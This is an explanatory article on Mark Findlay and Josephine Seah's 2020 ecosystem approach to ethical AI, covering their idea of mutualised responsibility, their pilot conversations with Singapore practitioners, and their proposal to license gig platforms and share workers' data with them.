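# Mark Findlay and Josephine Seah's ecosystem approach to ethical AI and data use

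## What Findlay and Seah proposed in place of top-down ethics codes

In 2020, Mark Findlay and Josephine Seah proposed an ecosystem approach to ethical AI, in which everyone who takes part in a decision about an AI system shares responsibility for making that decision fair. Governments and technology companies were issuing many ethical principles for AI at the time. These principles usually came from the top of an organisation, and Findlay and Seah doubted that they reached the people who design, build and use the systems. Their approach started with facilitated conversation among AI practitioners, whose job is to design, build, manage or secure these systems.

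Findlay and Seah both worked at the Centre for AI and Data Governance (CAIDG), which Singapore Management University launched in September 2018. Findlay directed it from January 2020 to the end of 2022, according to *Centre for AI and Data Governance Change of Directorship*, by the law school's dean, Lee Pey Woan. He had earlier spent over 20 years at the University of Sydney, where he held the chair in criminal justice, according to *Mark Findlay*, a profile by ISLC, a research centre at the University of Milan. Seah, a sociologist, was a research associate at CAIDG from 2019 to 2021, according to the centre's *Josephine Seah* (2021). Their main paper, *An Ecosystem Approach to Ethical AI and Data Use* (2020), first appeared as a 26-page working paper dated 12 May 2020. On 23 September they presented a six-page version under the same title at AI for Good, a conference of the engineers' association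 IEEE and the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU. The short version keeps the criticism of codes and the method of conversation. It omits the definition of an AI ecosystem, the appeal to village values and the reply to the objection that nobody ends up responsible when responsibility is shared.

### The codes they answered

A year earlier, three researchers at ETH Zurich, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), had reviewed 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, 88 percent of the documents dated from after 2016. Private companies had produced 22.6 percent and government agencies 21.4 percent, and the United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for two in five. No principle appeared in every document, but Jobin and colleagues described a convergence on five: transparency, justice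 and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. Findlay and Seah, who rely on this review, count six because they list justice and fairness separately.

Although the documents agreed on principles, they differed over what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how an organisation should put it into effect. Findlay and Seah's main complaint in the conference paper is that this consensus had not produced common practices, even though researchers had already published technical tools for the usual ethical problems. They take two explanations from the literature. Technicians may find the principles too abstract to relate to their daily work, or academics who research ethics may have too little contact with the developers who would apply their findings. They cite a 2019 study by Ville Vakkuri and colleagues, which found developers who knew that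 their work raised ethical problems but whose organisations gave them no adequate tools or methods for dealing with them.

A harsher criticism concerned motive. By 2020 critics were using the term "ethics washing" for the promotion of voluntary ethics to head off legislation, and Findlay and Seah forcefully repeated the charge. Google, Microsoft, IBM and Tencent had all published principles while developing the technology in question, and Findlay and Seah thought it naive to expect companies to keep voluntary promises under market pressure. They were also wary of the Partnership on AI, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Baidu, Facebook and Google. They quoted the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, who had argued that companies point to such memberships when they want to stifle talk of legal regulation. They also drew a comparison with corporate social responsibility, which in their view can turn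 into a management language that makes antisocial conduct look normal.

The ecosystem approach mainly addresses the reach of ethical principles, rather than companies' motives for adopting them. A company could host every conversation that Findlay and Seah recommend and still use them as publicity. The working paper even offers an incentive to do so, suggesting that customers may have more confidence in products that a company can present as "ethically interrogated and imbued".

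### Who belongs to the ecosystem

Findlay and Seah define the AI ecosystem in a footnote to the working paper, using the writer Kris Hammond's division of intelligence into sensing, reasoning and communicating. The ecosystem is the endeavour in which AI professionals create technology and use big data to help people do those three things. It also includes the clients who market an application and the customers who use it in their own decisions. A later note extends "end user" to the organisation that commissions a system and to third parties who obtain the technology or data through open source.

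Findlay and Seah use "ecosystem" to mean the people a system connects, and do not base the term on a larger ecological theory of regulation. The phrase "regulatory ecology" does not appear in either version of the paper or in their companion paper on platform work, *Data Imperialism* (2020).

The definition includes everyone who makes, sells or uses the system, but leaves out the people it sorts or scores unless they are also users. Findlay and Seah write of human dignity and of protecting the vulnerable, so they plainly want these people to benefit, but in the main paper they don't clearly include them among those who share responsibility. They treat data subjects, the people whom data describes, as participants only in the companion paper.

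### From risky decisions to shared fairness

Findlay and Seah argue that if adherence to ethical principles prevents social harm, it has to operate across the whole ecosystem, since guidelines that influence only one part will have a limited effect. Neither version of the paper tests whether adherence does prevent social harm.

Findlay and Seah see the risk of AI mainly in human decisions, because a person interprets the machine's output and acts on it. Bad technology or faulty data can make that person's decision worse but cannot justify it. Findlay and Seah assume that AI nearly always assists a human decision-maker, which fits a loan officer reading a credit score better than it fits software that acts without anyone checking each case. Even with such software, someone chose earlier to let it act, and the argument can apply to that choice instead.

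If the risk lies in decisions, a code helps only where the people making them apply it. Findlay and Seah use "decision-site" to mean a point in a project where someone makes a choice with ethical consequences. A project has many decision-sites, and senior managers are present at few of them. The example given is Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide that addresses organisations as a whole and relies on senior managers to carry it out. It gives engineers and end users little they can use immediately. Part of Findlay and Seah's research is to learn how "webs of deflection" form in such settings, so that people always treat an ethical problem as someone else's.

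Findlay and Seah propose mutualised responsibility, in which everyone who takes part in a decision is jointly responsible for its ethical outcome. Many codes list responsibility as a principle, but Findlay and Seah treat it as a duty to reach a fair result. They also refuse to make any one person, department or rank the arbiter of fairness. When participants accept the duty, it is meant to produce shared fairness, which they pursue and enjoy together. This fairness should then spread to the next decision-site, because AI projects pass decisions about data from one group to another.

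Findlay and Seah make fairness central partly because people tend to judge whether a decision is legitimate by whether it is fair. They also need a common standard, because principles such as transparency and accountability can conflict and ethical understandings differ between cultures. They borrow the term "ethical commensurability" from comparative philosophy, meaning that different ethical outlooks can be judged by one standard, and they propose fairness as that standard. This lets them keep a universal value while leaving the people at each decision-site to work out what it requires there.

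### Conversation, Habermas and the village

Findlay and Seah proposed using conversation to get people to accept the duty, and they tried this in a pilot. They hoped to find a "third space" where practitioners' working language could meet the abstract language of principles. Workshop participants who saw the principle of non-maleficence on a list immediately reduced it to "harm". A project team can ask who might be harmed by a design choice in the same meeting where it discusses cost and performance. Findlay and Seah want ethics to become an ordinary operational requirement like this, early in a project's life. In the conference paper, they describe their approach as a complement to top-down guidelines.

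Findlay and Seah draw on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas for the idea that discussion can produce norms. In his discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free, inclusive and reasoned discussion. Findlay and Seah hold this ideal up as a "mirror" to the way companies and state agencies announce principles. Some companies said they had tried out their principles on staff, but Findlay and Seah see this more as a validation exercise than a real debate about what the principles should be.

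Findlay and Seah draw only loosely on Habermas. They cite just one of his books, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, a history of public debate that he wrote some two decades before he worked out discourse ethics. Their method also cannot meet his standard. Employees do not speak free of pressure in front of team leaders, as Findlay and Seah acknowledge, and most of the people the system will affect are not in the room. A conversation among practitioners may well improve a team's grasp of a norm, but by Habermas's test it cannot justify that norm to outsiders.

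The working paper also draws on the idea of *kampong*, which the conference paper omits. The word is Malay for village, and Findlay and Seah use it as shorthand for a spirit of sharing benefits and doing business inclusively. They observe that the values most common in the codes, such as transparency, suit individuals who look after their own interests, while communal values such as dignity and solidarity rank lower. Kampong values would shift the emphasis from individual rights towards obligations within a community in which every participant has a stake. They warn that there is no single "Asian" philosophy, but still contrast a global west with a global east.

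Findlay kept developing the idea. In a November 2021 talk, summarised by the IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, he called for communities to help set the priorities and principles of AI. CAIDG's *Kampong Ethics* (2022) redefined the "Asian" mode of decision-making as whichever mode creates and maintains shared trust in a community. That definition avoids the stereotype but loses most of the cultural content, since a village anywhere could satisfy it. The 2020 argument depends little on the idea anyway. The conference paper recommends the same method without it, from the more practical premise that practitioners make many of the decisions that matter.

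### An invented example

In a hypothetical project, a supermarket chain, the client, commissions a tool to rank job applicants by how likely they are to stay for two years. The chain's code of ethics commits it to fairness. A data team prepares ten years of hiring records and notices that store managers rarely hired anyone over fifty. A developer at an outside supplier trains a model on the records and sets the minimum score an application needs to stay on the list. Store managers, the users, then decide whom to interview.

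| Decision-site in the invented project | Who holds responsibility under the code | Who holds it under mutualised responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The client sets the goal and an eight-week deadline | The chain's executives | The executives, the data team and the developer, who settle together whether the goal and deadline allow a fair result |
| The data team decides whether to use the old records | A compliance officer, if the code provides for one | The analysts, the client who supplied the records and the developer who will train the model on them |
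| The developer sets the cut-off score | The supplier's management | The developer, the analysts and the store managers who will rely on the score |
| A store manager follows or overrides the ranking | The chain's executives, through company policy | The store manager, with the client and the developer who shaped what the manager sees |

Findlay and Seah published no worked case like this one, so the right-hand column applies their general rule to facts they never considered. The difference is clearest at the second decision-site. Under the code, an analyst who spots the pattern can report it to compliance and carry on. The developer can say that the data arrived that way, and the store manager can say that the computer did the ranking. Under mutualised responsibility, none of these responses is enough, because the developer and the client took part in the decision to use the records and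 must account for it.

The scheme does not change the contract, so if the client refuses to extend the deadline, the analyst and the developer still have to meet it. Findlay and Seah concede that rank-and-file workers have limited control over what they build, and that their method needs managers who are willing to give up some power.

### Diluted responsibility and the meaning of fairness

Findlay and Seah argue in the working paper that mutualising responsibility need not reach the point where "everyone is responsible for everything", anticipating the worry that people will neglect a duty that everyone shares. The duty attaches to specific decisions and to the people who take part in them, and it may still require a particular individual to do a particular thing.

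This deals with about half of the problem. The scheme does narrow the group, since in the invented project the analyst does not answer for every interview and the store manager does not answer for the choice of records. But the worry remains within the group, because at least three parties share the decision about the old records and each can wait for another to object. The usual remedy is to give one person the duty to speak first, which fits poorly with Findlay and Seah's refusal to name an arbiter. On who should raise the alarm with senior management, they write only that mutualised responsibility "would collectivise that obligation and decision", which nearly restates the worry. Since they allow for individual duties, they could consistently require each decision-site to name someone who must raise concerns, and require the others to respond, but they do not.

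The difficulty grows when work passes between organisations, as it does between the supermarket and its supplier. In *Conversations on Ethical AI*, an account of a workshop held that March, Findlay and Seah (2020) asked what shared responsibility would mean once a data set or model changes hands, and how anyone could police it. They asked much the same question in the working paper two months later, but did not answer it.

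The other objection is that fairness means several things. Findlay and Seah accept this, and distinguish fair procedures, fair algorithms, fair outcomes and fair participation. They answer that people understand fairness intuitively and can recognise it without a definition: "Fair remains fair." This is a sensible reason to begin a conversation with fairness rather than with a word like solidarity, because practitioners can start talking at once.

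The approach fails when two intuitions about fairness conflict. Suppose 100 people under fifty and 100 people over fifty apply to the invented supermarket, and a single cut-off score shortlists 40 of the younger group and 20 of the older. A manager who thinks fairness means holding every applicant to the same score will defend the result. One who thinks it means giving each group the same chance will want 30 from each, which requires two different cut-offs. The developer can enter only one of these policies into the system. A participant in the March workshop told Findlay and Seah that what is fair "comes down to a question of context", and they warn that a single measure risks oversimplification. A conversation could usefully bring the disagreement into the open, but Findlay and Seah provide neither a procedure for choosing between the two meanings of fairness nor a good reason to include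 the applicants, and the group would need both to settle the matter.

### Where ethics gives way to law

Findlay and Seah do not claim that shared responsibility would be enough. They write in the working paper that ethics cannot replace regulation that compels compliance, and that leaving major decisions about freedom, identity and civil liberties to voluntary codes is never satisfactory. In a footnote, they point to enforced self-regulation, the legal scholar John Braithwaite's model in which a public agency approves and enforces the rules a firm writes for itself. In the main paper, they do not say how such an agency would treat mutualised responsibility, or whom it would penalise when a group makes an unfair decision.

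Findlay later put more weight on the law. After the release of ChatGPT, he told Hirdaramani in the interview *What will ethical AI governance in the age of ChatGPT look like?* that governments should stop relying solely on ethical frameworks. He described a move towards "ethics plus", which backs those frameworks with stronger legal controls. He cited the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments and companies shared personal data on a large scale and many of the protections that people expected from ethical practice "just disappeared".

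## What AI practitioners said in the pilot conversations

From November 2019 to April 2020, Findlay and Seah held focus groups and workshops with people who build AI systems. They wanted to know whom these people held responsible for ethics, and whether the published principles made sense in their work. *Researching AI and Data Governance*, Wong's CAIDG paper on the centre's methods, includes a January 2021 interview in which Seah said the project began after she noticed that the debate about responsible innovation drew mostly on Western experience. She wanted to hear from people working in Singapore and the surrounding region.

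The conversations were part of the AI Ethics Hub 4 Asia, a CAIDG project for researchers, practitioners, policy designers and the wider community. Findlay and Seah spoke to private consultants, young designers at a large multinational technology company, and developers at major state-sponsored organisations. Participants included technicians, project administrators, team leaders and management representatives. When pandemic restrictions stopped in-person meetings, the researchers continued the conversations online, with slightly more moderation.

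Findlay and Seah withheld the number of participants and the names of their employers because they had promised confidentiality. They were confident that the mix of participants was adequate for a pilot, but readers cannot check this. They did not seek a representative sample, and they accept in the working paper that any wider application is speculative. The pilot can show that some practitioners met a particular problem, but not how common it was.

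### How a conversation ran

Each conversation had three stages. Participants began by describing their own experience with AI and big data, which gave them time to start trusting the moderator and one another. They then compared their own idea of ethics with what their employers taught and with the published codes. For this stage, the researchers brought a table of eleven principles from a review of AI ethics guidelines. The group discussed what each principle meant and which should come first in a project.

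In the third stage, participants worked through hypothetical cases about issues such as bias, data integrity and accountability. Seah told Wong that the researchers asked participants who would be responsible if the same thing happened in their own company, and whom they would talk to about it. The conversation ended with a discussion of what language would make ethics useful in daily work. The researchers also offered to help with specific ethical problems.

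The researchers asked few questions and let participants steer the conversation. Findlay and Seah write that they did not intend to evaluate anyone's ethical compliance or professional competence. But on the project's web page, *AI Ethics Hub 4 Asia*, CAIDG offered organisations an "educational and audit facility". An employee who thought the conversation was an audit would have good reason to say less.

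### The workshop of 2 March 2020

The fullest public record of any session is the account Findlay and Seah posted three days after a workshop on 2 March 2020. They call it their first workshop, although the pilot had begun in November, so the earlier sessions were presumably focus groups. Four practitioners joined the two researchers. One young practitioner was a software engineer at an online marketplace, and another helped organisations automate routine work. The two more experienced participants came from marketing and banking. The banker had advised on the FEAT principles, a top-down AI code from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank.

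Findlay and Seah do not say who made each comment, so two comments may come from the same person. The comments differ on how much practitioners care. According to one, many people who handle user logs know that the personal information in them could leak and do harm. According to another, people are mostly unconcerned about ethical breaches, and the line they will not cross is "quite far off". In a third, the speaker called ethics an afterthought and cited Google, which in the speaker's view acted only after the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR.

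The first of five hypothetical cases concerned law enforcement. Biased data had led to unfair decisions, and the client refused to identify the biases in its earlier decisions. One participant said the designer in this position is "given a black box". Participants suggested defining the biases and cleaning them out of the data, or building the system on abstract data if cleaning it was not worth the effort. A participant also raised the client's use of the predictions, such as putting people on a watchlist, and asked what problem the system was supposed to solve.

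None of these replies addresses the client's refusal, which matters even to the technical remedy because a developer who does not know how the earlier decisions went wrong has little basis for defining the bias to remove. Someone would have to go back to the client and insist, but nobody in the published comments suggests who should do so.

The third case involved health records that could leak and a system that could distribute benefits or services unfairly. One participant proposed separating or protecting the private data but doubted that people would accept this on a tight timeline. Another said that at their work, after the GDPR, a data governance council had involved the data team when client data came in, because the team was legally liable. Of all the comments that Findlay and Seah published, this comes closest to an example of mutualised responsibility in practice. The same participant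 wanted more forums for raising such issues and asked what happens when the developers work outside the organisation.

When they suggested solutions, participants spoke of leaving out some of the data, correcting its bias, or removing attributes such as gender and ethnicity. Nobody mentioned the free software that IBM and Google had released, with some publicity, to help developers examine models for unfairness. Findlay and Seah found this notable but concluded only that it would be useful to learn whether practitioners knew of these tools and thought them practical. The four participants may have known of the tools without mentioning them. The same wording appears in the May working paper, so it is unclear whether the researchers looked for the same thing in other sessions.

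After the workshop, Findlay and Seah thought that recognising an ethical problem was only part of the difficulty. They became more interested in what an employee could do next, and whether the company had any way for a concern to change a decision.

### Whose problem it was

Two of the eight findings Findlay and Seah list from the whole pilot concern responsibility. Participants were confused about who was responsible, and they were unsure how far ethical problems arose at their own point in the development chain. One participant felt that simply building a model might involve no ethical thinking, because the work was so far removed from its outside effects.

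Another participant divided the principles according to business relationships. In this participant's view, a developer who builds a smart-city system for a company owes that company transparency, while justice and privacy are matters between the company and the people it serves. That is a fair description of who deals with whom, and it also helps explain how people come to treat ethics as someone else's job, since a developer who reasons this way can care sincerely about fairness and still leave it to the client.

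A third finding is that participants felt market pressure personally, which left them less time to think about ethics. Both versions of the paper open with a participant's remark that the main thing driving choices on a contract for another company is "meeting terms of the contract". The participant explained that people do what they need to do to finish, as long as nothing flagrant happens. In another comment, a participant said that researchers would not be working on their present projects if they had the choice.

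Participants disagreed about whether commerce always works against ethics. One at the March workshop thought competition prompts companies to behave ethically, and they would probably stop without it. Elsewhere in the pilot, a participant expected that aligning profit with social good would take "some crazy political revolution".

Findlay and Seah suggest that an organisation's size affects how it handles ethics. A multinational can give up some market share to protect its reputation and can afford dedicated ethics staff, while a small company tends to deal with ethics sporadically, when a crisis comes. This is plausible, but they do not link the published comments to types of employer, so readers cannot trace the contrast to what people said. Findlay and Seah call for research to measure these differences.

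### The rule that everyone broke

One participant told the researchers about noticing a breach of a data-transfer protocol and objecting to it. Everyone carried on anyway, including the people who had drafted the rules, because no feasible method of transfer would have satisfied both the protocol and the contract. The participant said that no personal data had leaked, but that people who set rules often disregard them "if push comes to shove".

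The incident may have been minor, and rewriting an unworkable rule may have been the sensible response. It is still the most revealing story in the pilot, because the usual explanations for ethical failure don't apply. The rule was specific, and an employee understood it, recognised the breach and spoke up. The people who had written the rule knew about the breach and helped decide to continue. It seems that a group can fully share a decision and still do what the contract requires.

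Conversation could help where people have not noticed a problem or do not know who is responsible for it, but here the participants would also have needed the power to change the contract or the protocol. The wording suggests that the same person made the remark about contracts at the start of the paper, so some of the pilot's most vivid evidence of commercial pressure may come from a single developer.

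Contracts came up again when the researchers, hoping to trace how information moved through a company, asked whether it documented its work and who could read the documents. According to Seah's account in Wong, staff "clammed up immediately" and cited non-disclosure agreements. Seah did not say whether this happened during the pilot or in a later round of conversations.

Seah concluded that a company stops asking whether its conduct is ethical once it believes a contract protects it. The episode does not quite establish that, because people who have signed a non-disclosure agreement may keep quiet simply because they promised to, whatever they think about ethics. Seah also considered other explanations, including a badly phrased question and a fear of liability. Her practical conclusion, that the researchers should ask practitioners about their contracts, is better supported.

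A contract can also protect people. One participant described strict drafting guidelines that prohibited passing data to third-party brokers, and a default under which the developer agreed not to use insights from the data beyond the client's project. In a note on the comments, Findlay and Seah call the place of ethics in AI contracts "a key issue", but they do not develop the point in the paper. The comments suggest that a clause negotiated at the start of a project might help a developer more than a conversation held halfway through.

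### Difficult words and the appeal of fairness

Participants also found ethical language inaccessible and principles hard to put into action, and they wanted a language that made operational and social sense. They had particular trouble with dignity and solidarity. One participant guessed that dignity might mean not exposing embarrassing personal information, then wondered whether privacy already covered it. At the March workshop, someone doubted that any principles beyond the first three on the list were useful and said that sustainability was not an AI question at all.

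These comments support Findlay and Seah's complaint that a list of principles does not explain what the principles mean. They also show what a conversation can add, since the participant who puzzled over dignity was working out a distinction that a code would leave unexplained. The published comments do not show whether the group understood dignity better by the end.

The other three findings are more encouraging. Participants were interested in how ethical standards relate to design, wanted help identifying ethical problems and structuring solutions, and regarded fairness as a central priority. The last finding supports using fairness as the common standard in mutualised responsibility.

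The researchers had built the hypothetical cases around fairness, so participants were likely to discuss it. At the March workshop, they asked participants to name the most important principle before showing them the list of principles. The published answers were avoiding harm, extending the idea of harm from individuals to humanity, and protecting one's own reputation and the company's. Nobody is recorded as choosing fairness. After seeing the list, one participant called fairness highly relevant, along with transparency and non-maleficence. On this evidence, practitioners readily accept fairness when someone suggests it, but it is not clear that they would have put it first.

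Participants also agreed on terms without settling what they meant. One participant took fairness to mean treating two parties identically from an objective point of view, and found social good much harder to define. This participant valued consistency because it lets an outside observer predict what a system will do and respond to it.

### From "confirmed" to "potential"

In the May 2020 working paper, Findlay and Seah write that the pilot "confirmed" their expectation that the method helps professionals apply ethical design. They expected it to improve regulatory compliance and bring operational and market advantage. In the conference paper that September, they write only that the method "has the potential" to help professionals connect their working language with the language of principles. The pilot ended in April, before either version appeared.

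The later wording is right because Findlay and Seah did not measure whether anyone designed a system differently after a conversation, or compare participants with a similar team that had no conversations. They also report no figures on compliance or sales. Participants may have found the sessions helpful, and the researchers noticed that people became more candid as they talked, but neither would show that anyone made different decisions at work.

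Findlay and Seah also selected the published comments, "with no thematic agenda in mind", and restructured them to protect confidentiality and give participants some ownership of the results. Some of the changes are visible by comparison with the March account, where a participant says "I think" people doing the work want to be ethical and that companies know an ethical reputation attracts the best workers. The working paper omits "I think", so the comment reads as a statement of fact. It also omits "In my experience" from another comment. These small cuts make personal impressions look more like findings.

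The pilot provides testimony that certain gaps exist. Seah told Wong that people already knew of these gaps in a general way, and that hearing practitioners describe them helped to legitimise the project. She singled out the finding that practitioners did not think about ethics in the systematic way set out for organisations in Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework. That finding is useful even though the group was small and unrepresentative.

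The pilot also covered only one side of the ecosystem. Findlay and Seah left users and policy analysts for later, so nobody spoke for those who rely on AI systems in their own decisions. One participant wanted clients and citizens to have a say as early as possible, but thought this would be a challenge for technicians, who have specialised training and little time for outsiders. The participant also expected early involvement to reduce public resistance to visual recognition. Consulting people to gain their acceptance would not necessarily let them reject the technology.

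By January 2021, the researchers had spoken to the same group a second time and were planning a third stage. In her interview with Wong, Seah described how the results had changed the research questions but did not mention any change in the participants' practice. In July 2021, she and Findlay released another working paper, *Communicating Ethics across the AI Ecosystem*, which CAIDG lists as Research Paper No. 07/2021.

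### Responsibility without power

The pilot's evidence supports a serious objection to the method. Junior staff cannot act on a responsibility if they have no power over the decision, and giving them the responsibility may only make them easier to blame. Widder and Nafus (2022) describe a similar limit in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The 27 AI engineers they interviewed often thought that the questions in ethics guidelines lay outside their agency, capability or responsibility.

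After the March workshop, Findlay and Seah asked whether a developer who raised ethical concerns could lose their job. In their working paper, they report that the pilot confirmed how much practitioners depend on the hierarchy above them. They respond that the method needs the support of top and middle managers, and that researchers should find out what those managers want in return.

Findlay and Seah argue that a tested ethical reputation should help managers recruit the best AI professionals, who want to work at such a company. They say this became apparent in their work with managers, and the participant's comment about reputation is consistent with this. However, they give no recruitment figures, and the argument does not appear in the conference paper. Persuading organisations to take part was slow. In one case, the researchers won approval because the conversations might improve internal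 training.

Findlay and Seah also considered who took part in the conversations. A manager who attends can hear directly what junior staff experience, but those staff may then speak less freely. Excluding managers does not remove the problem, because project teams have their own leaders. Findlay and Seah rely on trust to overcome this, and they report that participants often reflected honestly instead of repeating the company's position.

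This is a reasonable way to hold an honest conversation, but it does much less for employees once they go back to work. A manager can agree to a workshop without agreeing to delay a product, and a company gets the recruitment benefit as soon as applicants believe in its reputation. The need for consent probably also affected who took part, since the managers least willing to hear about ethics had the most reason to refuse.

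Findlay and Seah suggest safe forums and "pressure-valves" that staff could use before whistleblowing, but they don't specify what powers these would have. It would help developers, for example, to have a right to object in writing and receive an answer from a named manager before work continued. The participant who objected to the data transfer had no such right. The data team on the governance council was in a stronger position, because its legal liability gave the organisation a reason to involve it.

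## The proposal for platforms, data subjects and regulators

Seventeen days after their working paper on ethical AI, Findlay and Seah released *Data Imperialism*, a paper about delivery riders, drivers and others who find work through an app. They proposed that the state should license platforms, the companies that run these apps. To get a licence, a platform would have to agree with its workers on how it may use the data it collects about them.

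The paper, dated 29 May 2020, uses existing literature to argue for a regulatory design. Findlay and Seah's evidence for the problem comes from labour sociology, legal scholarship and press reports. They did no fieldwork, such as interviewing riders, and did not test the design on a platform, so they do not yet have evidence that it would work.

### What workers cannot see

A delivery app needs a rider's location to assign orders. The platform can also use the same records to predict traffic, or sell them to another company. Findlay and Seah call this secondary data, because it is a by-product of the work. They borrow the term "dual value production" from the researcher Niels van Doorn, who observed that a platform takes a cut of each transaction and also gains data about it. They suggest that profit from data is overtaking profit from labour, but they give no figures for what any platform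 earns from data.

According to Findlay and Seah, workers lack the basic data that would show what their labour is worth, so they cannot make an informed case for better pay. Even confirming past pay is hard, and the paper cites research on Uber drivers who spent many unpaid hours checking that the company had calculated their pay correctly. Findlay and Seah add that workers do not know what personal data the platform collects or who buys it.

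Findlay and Seah's proposed remedy for both is data looping, in which the platform regularly tells workers what data it produces about them and gives them access to it. An early footnote defines data looping as sharing aggregated data with the platform's users, but in the model itself the platform notifies each worker about that worker's own data. The difference matters because a rider needs figures from many riders to judge whether the pay is low, but only a personal notice to object to a sale of their data.

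Findlay and Seah think it is more productive to argue about who receives data than about who owns it, and they do not ask for workers to own the data. They want the regulator to examine the decisions that algorithms support, which they believe avoids the need to audit the algorithms themselves.

### A licence with conditions

The model adapts enforced self-regulation, which Braithwaite proposed in 1982 to control corporate crime. Under that approach, a public agency approves and enforces a firm's own rules. Findlay and Seah add automatic information sharing, because workers can hardly enforce rules about data they don't see.

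The table sets out the steps in order. The right-hand column is an invented illustration that follows one delivery rider's location data.

| Step in the model | The invented rider's location data |
|---|---|
| A state agency licenses platforms and makes openness about data a condition | A food delivery app applies for a licence |
| The agency surveys the personal data that platforms produce automatically, with help from data protection authorities and the platforms | The survey reveals that the app records the rider's position every five seconds, even between orders, and sells the records to a property company |
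| The platform settles guidelines with its workers on how it may use the data | The riders accept tracking during shifts, and the platform agrees to stop when they log off and to sell only combined records that identify nobody |
| The agency approves the guidelines and can carry out random audits | The agency approves the terms and later inspects the app's records |
| Data looping keeps workers informed, and the agency teaches them to use what they receive | A monthly notice lists what the app recorded and who bought it |
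| Disputes go to a "negotiation table", with the agency in reserve | The notice shows tracking on a day off, so the rider complains, and the agency intervenes if the two sides cannot settle |

The proposal depends most on its third step, but Findlay and Seah do not say who would speak for the riders or what would happen if the riders rejected the platform's terms. If the agency refused a licence until both sides agreed, riders could hold out for better terms. If it could approve the guidelines over the riders' objections, they would have little more than a right to be consulted.

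Findlay and Seah acknowledge many practical obstacles. Someone has to find the data, separate it from commercially sensitive information and protect the privacy of the people it describes. Workers need training and simple tools to understand it. Platforms claim to own the data and will resist anything that lowers its market value.

Findlay and Seah leave the questions of ownership and cost to arbitration between the agency and the platform's managers. This excludes workers from a decision that could determine how much they get to see.

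Findlay and Seah also worry about capture, which in regulation usually means that an industry comes to control its regulator. Here, they fear that better-informed participants, including external regulators, will steer workers who do not understand the data or the purpose of the scheme. Yet they rely on the agency to train those workers. Independent advisers would be a safer choice for that training.

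To overcome platforms' resistance, the agency would begin with commands and move towards self-regulation as platforms came to see its benefits. Findlay and Seah cite Braithwaite's view that most participants in such schemes eventually prefer voluntary compliance. That may be too hopeful for a platform whose income from selling data depends on its workers not knowing about the sales.

### Unions, cooperatives and algorithmic regulation

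Findlay and Seah value collective bargaining but think a return to it risks "anachronism". Unions traditionally bargained over labour and its productivity, whereas platforms also profit from the data that labour produces. Platform workers are harder to organise, too, because they are scattered.

The paper names several platform cooperatives, including the worker-owned Green Taxi and the cleaning service Up & Go, but gives no separate reason for finding them insufficient. The reason may be the monopoly-like network effects it mentions, since a small cooperative struggles to win customers from a widely used app.

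Under algorithmic regulation, public authorities would use platforms' own data to supervise them, for example through digital audits. Findlay and Seah object that supporters of this approach often fail to say whom it should benefit. A regulator could confirm that a system is accurate and robust without improving anything for workers.

The argument against relying on unions is the weakest of these, because a union can bargain over data as well as wages. The paper's own examples include Fair Crowd Work, a service the German union IG Metall created to collect and share ratings of platforms' working conditions. Findlay and Seah also expect labour organisations to help ensure that workers take part in writing and running the new rules, so in practice their model depends on unions or something very like them.

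### Information and bargaining power

Findlay and Seah accept that more information does not by itself give workers more power. They call for "enabling external market modifications" to help informed workers take part in decisions, but say little about what these would be beyond the licence and public campaigns.

Later court cases are a better test of what information can do. *Data Laws at Work* (2025), by the legal scholar Veena Dubal, examines lawsuits that Uber and Ola ride-hailing drivers brought under the GDPR. With support from a union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, the drivers won access to information about pay and dismissals, but they have not been able to use it to reduce the harm systematically.

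Dubal would rather see laws that restrict harmful practices than laws that mainly reveal them, for two reasons. First, the law places workers under their employer's authority, so knowing how a system treats them does not free them to refuse it. Second, automated systems may set a worker's pay or rating by constantly comparing them with other workers, so a driver can receive a complete personal file and still not understand why their pay changed.

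The drivers' experience counts against Findlay and Seah's prediction that "information emancipation" would make it unsustainable for platforms to profit without responsibility. It does not show that the whole model would fail, because the drivers were using a right of access without a licensing agency to approve the company's rules or audit its records.

Information is more useful to workers who can act together. Findlay and Seah mention Uber and Lyft drivers at an airport near Washington who coordinated their time on the apps to trigger higher fares. The drivers needed to understand only one pricing rule, and they gained because enough of them joined in. *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (2024) proposes that workers pool their data where regulation is lacking. This would let riders compare their pay without waiting for the platform to publish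 averages.

Data looping alone would probably change the balance of power between platforms and workers very little. A rider who learns that local pay has fallen can use the figure in a negotiation, but the platform needs a reason to negotiate. A Fairwork Foundation report that Findlay and Seah cite found that only five of 120 platforms had direct policies to raise pay during the pandemic, and it found no evidence of platforms engaging with worker associations. The licence could give platforms a reason to negotiate if the agency made the workers' agreement a firm condition.

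### The two papers of May 2020

In their paper of 12 May, Findlay and Seah begin with a voluntary conversation, which a company can decline. In their paper of 29 May, they begin with a licence that the state can refuse to grant. The two approaches are compatible, because Findlay and Seah held in the earlier paper that ethics cannot replace compulsory regulation, and they suggest in the later one that licensing could help make organisations comply with ethical principles.

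The two could also make up for each other's weaknesses. Conversations might help a platform's engineers notice that they have no good reason to track riders between orders, and the licence would give their managers a reason to let them change the system. When the data-transfer protocol in the pilot clashed with the contract, an outside auditor might have made the parties rewrite one document or the other.

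Findlay and Seah do not combine the schemes, and doing so would take some work. Mutualised responsibility has no arbiter, whereas the licensing model gives much of that role to an agency, which at least offers a way to settle disputes between conflicting ideas of fairness. The conversations also involved engineers but not the people their systems affect, while the platform model includes those people without giving engineers a defined role.

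### Data reuse and digital self-determination

Findlay returned to the subject with Mabel Choo, also at Singapore Management University. In *Data Reuse and its Impacts on Digital Labour Platforms*, Choo and Findlay (2021) argue that hidden reuse of data harms data subjects and their communities by keeping them uninformed. They support digital self-determination, which would return decisions about managing data to the people it describes. They also review open-access projects that use data for the public good.

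Choo and Findlay are more favourable to organised labour than the 2020 paper is. They describe the organisation of gig workers as a way for vulnerable data subjects to assert their own priorities and rebalance the trade in data. But they consider both this and open access insufficient without campaigns to tell people how companies reuse their data and what they can do about it.

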